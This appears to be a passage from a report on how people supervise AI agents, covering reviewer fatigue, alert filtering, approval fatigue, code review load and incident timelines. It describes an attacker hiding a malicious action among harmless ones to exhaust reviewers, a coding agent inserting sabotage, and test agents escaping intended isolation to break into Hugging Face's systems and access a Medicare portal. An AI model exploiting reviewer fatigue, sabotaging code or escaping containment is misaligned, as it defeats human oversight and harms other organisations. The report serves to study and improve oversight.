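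Felt responsibility was measured with a questionnaire, which doesn't show how carefully people checked. In the circuit-board experiment, for example, people working with a robot felt as responsible as those working alone but found fewer defects. The drone study measured decision time, but only from the moment the actions appeared. That leaves out the preceding ten seconds, when a real supervisor would be noticing the problem and working out what was wrong.

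The study also can't show whether people given only one option would reject a bad one. Participants with a single option rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions, but that option was the right action in nine flights out of ten, and in the tenth, rejecting it would not have saved the drone.

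## What helps people intervene sooner?

Sending a busy person fewer alerts shortens their queue, but some of the alerts held back may be about real dangers. A designer therefore has to decide how suspicious a case must look before a person sees it.

### How many alerts to pass on

Suppose a day's work contains 10 dangerous cases. A strict filter sends a reviewer 50 cases, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The reviewer has time to read each case carefully and recognises 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, so they stop 7.6 on average. A looser filter sends 500 cases, including all 10 dangerous ones. The reviewer has to rush and recognises 60 per cent of them, so they stop 6 on average.

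| | 50 cases sent | 500 cases sent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers the filter holds back | 2 | 0 |
| Dangers the reviewer misses | 0.4 | 4 |
| Dangers stopped | 7.6 | 6 |

The looser filter would be better if the reviewer still recognised more than 76 per cent of the dangers among 500 cases. To choose the right threshold, an organisation would therefore have to measure how much the reviewer's catch rate falls as the workload grows.

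The number of cases also affects how soon a reviewer can finish. At two minutes each, 50 cases take 1 hour 40 minutes, but 500 take nearly 17 hours, so the reviewer would finish on the third eight-hour day. Finishing all 500 on the first day would leave less than a minute per case.

Some evidence suggests that selecting cases for people to review helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which sending people selected cases, instead of having them oversee everything, raised the detection rate by about 15 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It warns that the gain may not hold at another threshold.

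### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets worse as requests from an AI coding agent pile up. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every danger in the first 25 reviews. They then lose 2 percentage points with each further review until, 40 reviews later, they catch only one danger in five.

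The simulation used 125 agent actions, which Turan had labelled as 42 safe, 52 needing approval and 31 that should be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the reviewer. The penalty for wrongly allowing an action was 50 points if it should have been blocked and 5 if it needed approval. Sending the reviewer a safe action carried a 1-point penalty. Without fatigue, sending the reviewer almost every action gave the lowest total penalty. With fatigue, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw about two-thirds of all actions.

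| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer was sent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this is a modelling result, not a study of people. The model assumes that reviewers tire, so it was almost certain to show that too many reviews do harm. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake and that a tired one never recovers, even after a break. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so the best share of actions to send for review would differ in practice. The results show how to calculate a threshold once someone has measured how real reviewers tire.

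In the same model, an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If a cautious filter sends 88 per cent of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, an attacker who uses 50 harmless actions succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the filter sends only 26 per cent, the attacker needs more than about 100 harmless actions to have any success. Sending fewer actions to the reviewer works as a defence only if the malicious action itself looks risky enough to be sent.

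Observations of real reviewers are harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents approved 27.9 per cent of it in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. They may have become less careful, they may have learned what to look for, or the code may have improved. The model also leaves out people who stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turned on auto-approve to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

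### When to take control and when to give it back

A supervisor who has stepped in also has to decide how long to stay. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* treats an agent's errors as partly contagious, since an agent that acts on one mistaken belief may make further mistakes because of it. In the simulated project used to test this idea, errors of type *i* occur at the rate

λᵢ = μᵢ + (1 − e) × Σ A(1 + ρr)^(−β).

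μᵢ is the base rate and e is the human's checking effort. The sum runs over all past errors, and r is the time since each one. The constants A, ρ and β set how strongly a past error raises the rate and how fast that effect fades, and they depend on the types of error. Checking weakens the effect of past errors but doesn't change the base rate.

The controller chooses when to switch between human and AI control so as to maximise the expected value of

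g(X(T)) + ∫ (f(X) − C − κν²/2) dt − ηR/2 − χJ.

The first term is the value of the project's final quality, and f is the value of its quality along the way. C measures the resources used as the project runs, including the human's time. R measures how unstable the quality was, J counts the switches, and χ is the penalty for each switch. The constants κ and η weight the penalties for frequent switching and instability.

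The controller sets only the rate of switching, ν, not the exact moment. For example, at a rate of 2 an hour, the average wait for a takeover is 30 minutes, and the chance of one within 10 minutes is 28 per cent. The model therefore covers how to share out supervision over a project, and an emergency stop would need a separate mechanism.

A learning algorithm that remembered when errors had occurred did better than never switching control between the human and the AI. When the AI started in control, the algorithm scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the human started, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the human in control. Without that memory, the algorithm scored −97.2 when the human started, which was worse than never switching.

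The best share of time for the human to be in charge depended heavily on the simulation's assumptions. When the AI started in control, that share was 46.4 per cent at the main setting, 0.9 per cent if errors were half as contagious, and 73.6 per cent if they were 1.5 times as contagious. Raising the human's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its main value cut the share from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. An organisation that copied the policy without estimating these quantities for its own work could supervise far too much or too little.

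Recorded errors provide some evidence of contagion, meaning that one error makes later ones more likely. In 78 coding-agent sessions set aside for testing, knowing about earlier errors improved predictions of when later ones would occur. This is a reason to watch an agent more closely after an error, but it doesn't show that human checking stops one error from leading to another, which is an assumption built into the model.

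The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly, which often did not happen in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* acknowledges that late detection lets errors accumulate and may make it worth keeping a human in control for longer.

### Robots that learn when to ask for help

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested selective alerts with twenty participants, mostly novices. Each participant supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area in three ten-minute sessions. Throughout each session, they also had to check whether the robot had labelled objects correctly, which gave them a reason to look away from its route.

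One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, a policy learned from simulated missions determined when to request help. Its training rewarded alerts that led to useful help and penalised those raised when the robot could have managed alone.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
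|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy did significantly better than the fixed rule on area explored, number of alerts, success rate and workload. The differences in recovery time and trust were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports using learned alerts to direct a person's attention to moments when help is useful, but it doesn't show that they make people respond faster. Recovery time also includes the time the robot took to get moving again, and the two policies raised alerts in different situations.

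Participants explored more with fewer interruptions but did not trust the robot more, so better supervision does not seem to require higher trust. Several said the alerts were most useful when they were busy checking objects, which fits Bahodi and colleagues' earlier finding that warnings matter most when people have a lot to watch.

Applying the method to safety would require a different training goal. The policy learned to increase the area explored, so its training did little to encourage requests for help with dangers that didn't slow the robot down. Jiang and colleagues measured how often alerts succeeded. A safety team would also need to know how often the robot needed help but didn't request it, which the study didn't measure.

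### Changing hospital alarm settings

Hospitals can reduce alarms by adjusting a monitor's limits to suit the patient. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues tested this in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018) with 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward. Participants looked after three mannequins, one of which was connected to a monitor, while making phone calls, entering test results and giving medicine. Half had the monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms, and half had adjusted settings, which produced 11. Both settings produced the same eight actionable alarms.

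Participants with adjusted settings dealt with 86.7 per cent of their alarms, compared with 68.9 per cent for those with default settings. They handled 2.6 per cent of the alarms they dealt with incorrectly, compared with 9.5 per cent for the default group. They also had a lower workload score (52.4 compared with 57.6).

With adjusted settings, people dealt with a higher percentage of alarms but fewer alarms in total, about 9.5 out of 11 compared with 12.4 out of 18 with default settings. At least 6.5 of the 9.5 must have been actionable, because only three of the 11 were not. With default settings, people could have dealt with anywhere from 2.4 to all eight of the actionable alarms. The published averages therefore can't show whether people dealt with more actionable alarms with adjusted settings, or how many more.

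The trial did not measure response times, but each alarm stopped after 75 seconds, so anyone who dealt with an alarm did so within that time. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers knew which alarms were unnecessary and removed only those. On a real ward, a wider alarm limit may also silence an alarm that matters.

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised trial that lowered the alarm limit for blood oxygen from 90 to 85 per cent. This cut alarms by 61 per cent, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. The trial's data also suggested that a 15-second delay before each alarm would remove about as many alarms. However, the delay would mean later detection of sudden, severe drops.

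In the Dutch neonatal unit, low-oxygen alarms lasted a median of 10 seconds, so an extra 15-second delay would have silenced more than half of them. It would also have made the remaining alarms sound 15 seconds later. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much sooner nurses would respond to those alarms without the short ones.

The review found eight studies of ways to reduce alarms, each in a single hospital. Only two were experiments, and only four met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias. Five introduced several changes at once, so nobody could tell which one worked. Paine and colleagues call wider limits, alarm delays and better electrodes "promising but still unproven".

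The review covers whether these changes reduced alarms, not whether nurses then responded sooner. One observational study in it suggests roughly how much time could be saved. On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. Even if the alarms caused the whole difference, removing them would save about 12 seconds per response.

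### Showing reviewers what an action would do

Another approach is to make each alert easier to judge. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this on AI agents' requests for permission to act. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later makes a harmless-looking request to send the auditor report.csv, a file it built from the raw invoices.

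Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed events in time order, while the other put the user's instruction at the top and stated what the action would do, with links to the evidence.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
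| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving people more information had a larger effect on unsafe approvals than rearranging the same facts, but it also more than doubled decision time. Rearranging the facts cut decision time by about 5 seconds. It may also have reduced unsafe approvals. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

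A fuller screen takes up more of a reviewer's time. At 90 requests an hour, a reviewer who takes 16.3 seconds per request is busy 41 per cent of the time, while one who takes 33.2 seconds is busy 83 per cent of the time. A team that adopts the fuller screen may therefore have to send each reviewer fewer requests.

The volunteers saw only correct statements of consequences. In a separate test, the software that would produce those statements detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. A reviewer who had learned to rely on the statements might miss many of the violations the software did not detect.

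### An automatic manoeuvre that gives people longer

An automatic safe action, such as slowing a vessel, can help an operator intervene in time without responding faster, because it postpones the harm. A vessel 100 metres from a hazard would reach it in 32 seconds at 6 knots but in 194 seconds at 1 knot, ignoring the time it takes to slow down. An operator who needs a minute to take control would be too late at 6 knots but would have more than two minutes to spare at 1 knot.

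*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that chooses a cautious manoeuvre for a small autonomous vessel after an alert. Software marks several short paths over open water on the camera image. An AI model that interprets images and text then picks one of the paths or keeps the vessel where it is. The operator can override the choice with a joystick at any time. The system can't change the overall voyage plan.

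The researchers tested it on 40 harbour scenes involving fires, diving flags, people in the water and warning signs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best AI model chose an acceptable path in 68 per cent of scenes. Always staying put was acceptable in 45 per cent, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50 per cent. The uncertainty ranges overlap because there were so few scenes. Diving flags and people in the water, which are small in the image, were the most difficult.

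In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the chosen path left the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. Staying put would have kept the distance unchanged, so most of the benefit over keeping course came from not moving towards the fire.

In five runs at sea, the whole sequence worked, from the alert through the automatic manoeuvre to human control. But a person triggered the alert, and the AI model took about 30 seconds to choose a path. An operator already at the desk might need only about 20 seconds to take control, so the manoeuvre could start too late. Faster models took less than 10 seconds but chose acceptable paths somewhat less often.

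The runs did not test whether operators intervened in time more often with the manoeuvre than without it. People may respond more slowly when they know the system has acted, as drivers did when they had more time. But a delay of a second or two would matter little if the manoeuvre gained a minute. A larger risk is that the "safe" action is wrong for the situation, as it was when an engine shutdown left the *Viking Sky* drifting towards the shore.

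### Rotation, caseload limits and planted tests

The evidence that rotating reviewers counters fatigue is mostly indirect. Mackworth's observers missed more and the Philadelphia nurses slowed down as time went on, but this doesn't show how much a fresh reviewer would help, because that person first has to learn what is going on. If a handover took 3 minutes every half hour and nobody reviewed alerts during handovers, they would use 10 per cent of the available time. A team already busy 90 per cent of the time would then have no spare capacity.

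Rotation should be less disruptive when each request stands alone than when the new person has to take over a developing emergency. But it might do little about the rise in approvals in *Habituation at the Gate*, which occurred as reviewers gained experience and not just over a single shift. Rotation still needs a trial among people who review AI agents.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses a caseload limit as

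V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewer time available. If 300 outputs need 4 minutes each, they require 20 hours of review. A team with 15 hours can cover only 75 per cent of that work, so it must skip some outputs or hurry. If outputs arrive at random, the team also needs spare capacity to keep the queue short.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The report also recommends that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and that people handle actions that are novel, irreversible or have a large impact. These recommendations are sensible,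 but the report offers no trial showing that a particular limit improves detection or response times.

Reid and colleagues also recommend planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them, but again they report no trial of its effect. Because the organisation knows exactly when each planted error appeared, it could at least measure how long reviewers take to respond, which it can't do for a real danger that everyone overlooked.

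Testing reviewers with a small number of planted errors can give false reassurance. A reviewer who misses one danger in ten would still catch 20 out of 20 planted errors about 12 per cent of the time. The planted errors also have to be as hard to recognise as real ones, and each one adds to the reviewer's workload.

Part of the recommendation is to compare what reviewers catch when they have plenty of time with what they catch under their normal load. A team could plant the same kinds of error in batches of 50 and 500 cases and use the two catch rates to set its filter.

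## What do records of people supervising AI agents show?

Usage logs, code archives and incident reports show how people supervise AI agents in their ordinary work, whereas planted errors can show how well reviewers do in a test. Most of these records don't include whether an intervention was needed or came in time.

### From approving each step to watching

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it asks its user to approve each action, but the user can switch on full auto-approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the tool's logs to compare new and experienced users. jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the study, gives these figures:

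| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from the user's message until the agent stops. For auto-approve, new users have fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users have 750 or more.

The two increases are compatible. Experienced users seem to trust the agent more, but those on auto-approve can't refuse a bad action beforehand and can only stop the agent while it is working. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* therefore concludes that experienced users tend to no longer review each action and to step in only when needed. In the terms used for ships and cars, they have moved from answering requests to starting takeovers.

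This explanation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. More than half of experienced users' sessions may still involve some manual approval, and the extra interruptions could come from those sessions. Longer turns could also raise the share of turns that users interrupt, even if they watch no more closely. For example, a user who interrupts at a constant rate per minute and ends 5 per cent of turns this way would interrupt 9.75 per cent (1 − 0.95²) if the turns were twice as long. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but that figure covers all users, and experienced users may give the agent longer tasks.

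The interruption rate also can't show whether people stepped in on time, because it includes neither the intervention time nor the time budget it would have to be compared with. A user may interrupt because the agent has just deleted the wrong file, because it is about to, or because they have thought of a better way to word the request. Of these, only interrupting before the deletion prevents harm. The 91 per cent of turns without an interruption are just as ambiguous, since they include turns in which nothing went wrong and turns in which nobody noticed a problem.

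The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A user could watch all of a 45-second turn, but few would watch for 45 minutes, and the vigilance experiments suggest that those who tried would miss more as time went on.

Researchers could check whether interruptions were timely by having reviewers mark, in a sample of sessions, when each problem first became visible, when the user acted and when the damage was done. The sample would have to include sessions without interruptions, because those contain the problems that everyone missed.

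### Who the experienced users are

Experienced users differ from new ones in other ways besides experience. The auto-approve data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study about five months later, in February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged nearly five a day, including weekends. These people probably use the agent for their main job, and may have set up tests and backups that make auto-approve safer.

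People who had bad results with the agent may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions. If so, auto-approve would look more common among experienced users even if no one had changed their habits. Comparing each person's first 50 sessions with their own later ones would avoid this problem, though it would still leave out everyone who quit.

Anthropic itself notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the increase may come from users changing the setting to suit a preference they already had, rather than from growing trust in the agent.

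Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the agent and benefits when customers let it do more. The study describes existing models as capable of more autonomy than people give them. This treats the remaining supervision as unused capacity, but a cautious user might consider it a sensible safety margin. Outsiders can't recalculate the figures because they don't have the logs. Readers can still use the figures, particularly since more frequent interruptions don't make the product look good, but they have reason to trust the counts more than the study's interpretation of them.

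### Approval fatigue

Some users may switch to auto-approve because they are tired of approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes accounts from two developers of AI agents, Perplexity and Anthropic, of approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another begin to approve them with little thought.

These companies see far more approval requests than any outside researcher, so their accounts are worth considering. But they are not measurements, and a company that reports approval fatigue may also sell a remedy, such as an agent that asks for approval less often.

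A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 per cent of agents' permission requests. Suppose 1 request in 100 is dangerous. A user who made no mistakes would approve 99 per cent. A user could approve 93 per cent by rejecting the dangerous request and six harmless ones, which would stop every danger, or by rejecting seven in every 100 at random, which would let through 93 per cent of the dangerous requests on average.

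To show fatigue, a study would have to find that the same person catches fewer dangerous requests as the number of requests grows. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer assumes this decline but doesn't measure it. As with alarm fatigue among nurses, a person may instead approve requests faster because they have learned which ones are harmless.

Switching to auto-approve ends the fatigue of approving requests, but it also removes the only point where the agent has to wait for the user. Users who approve carelessly might still notice something odd in a request on the screen, but with auto-approve they have to be watching the agent to notice it.

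### Watching several agents at once

Many developers now run several agents at once, which makes each one harder to watch. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly work this way. Running three sessions at once was most common. The developers typically started another agent because they were waiting for the first, so they spent time directing the second when they could have been watching the first. One developer who ran five or six at a time described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

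Nobody could read everything these agents write, so supervisors have to depend on summaries and alerts. Long and colleagues cite a finding that coding agents produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads, and three working continuously would write about 19 to 26 times as fast.

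ParallelPilot is a tool that helps developers divide work into tasks, keeps a log of each agent, and has a dashboard that shows which agents have finished, stalled or need an answer. Sixteen developers each worked on two 20-minute sets of coding tasks, one with the tool and one without it. Half used the tool first.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
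| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Interventions redirected the agent successfully (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the last two were not. Developers thought they were much better at noticing when an agent needed intervention, but hardly better at correcting the problem.

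The last three rows are the developers' own ratings. Nobody timed how long a stalled agent waited or judged whether an intervention was correct. The participants also worked for the company whose researchers built the tool, and may have rated it generously. A sample of 16 people could easily have been too small to detect a modest improvement in intervention success. The results do show that any improvement was much smaller than the change in noticing.

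Long and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but not whether a running agent is doing the right thing. To find that out, the developer has to look at the code, and several participants said they did this less with the tool. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward", and others said that having to check each session by hand had refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing. The tool saved them that effort, but they then remembered less about what an agent had been doing when it needed correcting.

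Marine engineers likewise noticed some engine faults less often with a simpler display. The coding tasks did not require participants to review code, so they had little reason to look for mistakes the agent had not reported. The study's results therefore apply best to agents that stop and ask for help.

For mistakes that an agent doesn't report, Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with an explicit on-screen warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alert. If the two figures are comparable, the warning helped many developers. A faster or louder warning would not have helped those who saw it and went ahead.

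### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Companies have long required a second programmer to review code changes before merging them into the main code. A set of changes submitted for review is called a pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

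The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, average monthly output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests per person in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers by then, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

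Over the study period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Applying these shares to the growth in volume shows roughly what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of earlier work:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
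| A person reviewed without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Late in the period, the company began to let some pull requests through with only automated approval.

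A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to fix. But if reviewers had examined the extra work as closely as before, and its quality had stayed the same, the number of comments should have grown with the amount of work. Either the code improved, reviewers looked less closely, or they left the details to the automated reviewer, but the records don't show which.

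He and colleagues looked for damage and found little. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. A company that examines its code less may also take longer to find problems in it.

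After adjustment for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other work in the same month. This delay is safer than most in this field because code waiting for review is not yet running, so a slow review doesn't let harm through. The danger is that reviewers will look less closely to keep to the schedule, as people do when a queue grows. When an agent is on auto-approve, the delay itself is dangerous because the agent keeps working while its supervisor is busy.

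Conditions at the company favoured a large increase, because it paid for AI tools without limits and had a public target. Other companies may see smaller increases and have less trouble keeping up.

### Do people review AI-written code less carefully?

The records suggest that volume matters more than any tendency to trust code too much because an AI wrote it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to receive a human review as the same author's other pull requests in the same month.

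*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. A few very productive contributors seem to account for the gap, and the typical contributor's AI-written work got as much review as anyone else's.

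Review rates were lowest for people the study calls fleet operators, falling below 30 per cent. But reviewers had looked at only about half of their pull requests in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written ones. Some of the gap between fleet operators and other groups is therefore due to who they are and how their teams work, though the AI tools may have widened it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that when a person worked with an AI on a pull request, projects usually closed it without any explicit review. Contributors with little history in a project got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true for work done without AI. These newcomers may have chosen small, safe tasks. If they didn't, projects are giving the least scrutiny to AI-assisted work from people who don't know the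 code well.

These studies all record whether a review happened, but none shows whether a reviewer would have noticed a serious fault, or how soon.

### Alerts before the Hugging Face attack

In security operations centres, analysts sort alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). The analysts complained of many false alarms, but said that in many of these cases the software had correctly detected something harmless. For example, an alert may correctly report that someone copied thousands of files when the person was making a backup. Like the heart-rate alarms in the Philadelphia hospital, such alerts are valid but not actionable, and an analyst has to know the organisation well to tell them from alerts about real attacks.

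That kind of judgement played a part in the most serious recorded failure to stop AI agents in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates when its staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did | Days from the start of the attack |
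|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | A system failure and an alert led staff to open an investigation and take the affected service offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resumed | 4 before |
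| 11–13 July | The attack took place | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | 5 after |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert at OpenAI | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, told Hugging Face and began containment | 9 after |

How slow OpenAI was to respond depends on which event you count from. Its staff began to contain the agents about a day after the alert on 19 July, which would be a reasonable time for a complicated investigation. But they began nine days after the attack started, 23 days after the alert on 27 June, and about eight weeks after an internal team first saw something wrong.

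Staff investigated the alert on 27 June, traced it to the right test and decided they didn't need to stop the test. They had an obvious harmless explanation, because the test was meant to make agents attack computers. When an organisation has ordered an attack, an alert about one is weak evidence of trouble, and it is difficult to tell whether the attack has gone outside its limits. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time.

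On 5 July, staff intervened by shutting down the service and closing the weaknesses they had found, but this did not change the agents' behaviour. Staff let the tests resume two days later, and the agents had reached the internet again by 8 July.

Part of the reason was that information did not reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was. A team had seen it in May, and responders had seen it again in June. Any chain in which a first reviewer decides what to pass on has this weakness. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and Axios reported the delay in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

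Hugging Face was quicker, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Its decision was easier because nobody had authorised the activity on its systems and the company had no reason to let it continue.

### A thirty-minute limit

OpenAI has since changed what happens when its staff are unsure. Software now monitors the agents' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff can be called at any hour about the most severe alerts. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

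On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the work unless someone shows that it is safe. Pausing when uncertain makes sense here because a needless pause wastes some computing time, while a delay in stopping may cause another company to lose its data. The automatic stop would go further than a ship's watch alarm, which only calls more people.

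If both limits hold, OpenAI would pause a dangerous test within about an hour of the first worrying sign. OpenAI reports that the agents went from controlling a single process at Hugging Face to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so an hour would usually be soon enough. But if most alerts are false, staff will have to clear each one within half an hour or stop valuable work, and they may start to clear alerts too readily.

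OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement about its own system after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert might also have made no difference under the old rules, since staff received an alert 14 days before the attack and let the test continue. The change in the burden of proof is probably more important than the extra day of warning.

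### A slower discovery

OpenAI took longer to discover another case. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

These failures need different remedies. Better monitoring could shorten the period before anyone knew. Better alerts would not have shortened the remaining weeks, which came after discovery, and a deadline for notifying the affected organisation would be more useful there. The dates alone don't show whether a tool raised an alert in June that somebody dismissed, or whether there was no alert.

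Two incidents at one company are too few to show how long such discoveries usually take. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Nobody can calculate a typical delay until companies publish, for each case, when the problem began, when an alert sounded, when a person looked at it, when they acted and when they told those affected. Companies would need to include the cases they stopped in time.

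*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that leading companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may then struggle to understand and check that oversight.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which it classifies mainly by their purpose. These include many systems used in hiring, credit and medical devices. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it acts on its own.

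Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

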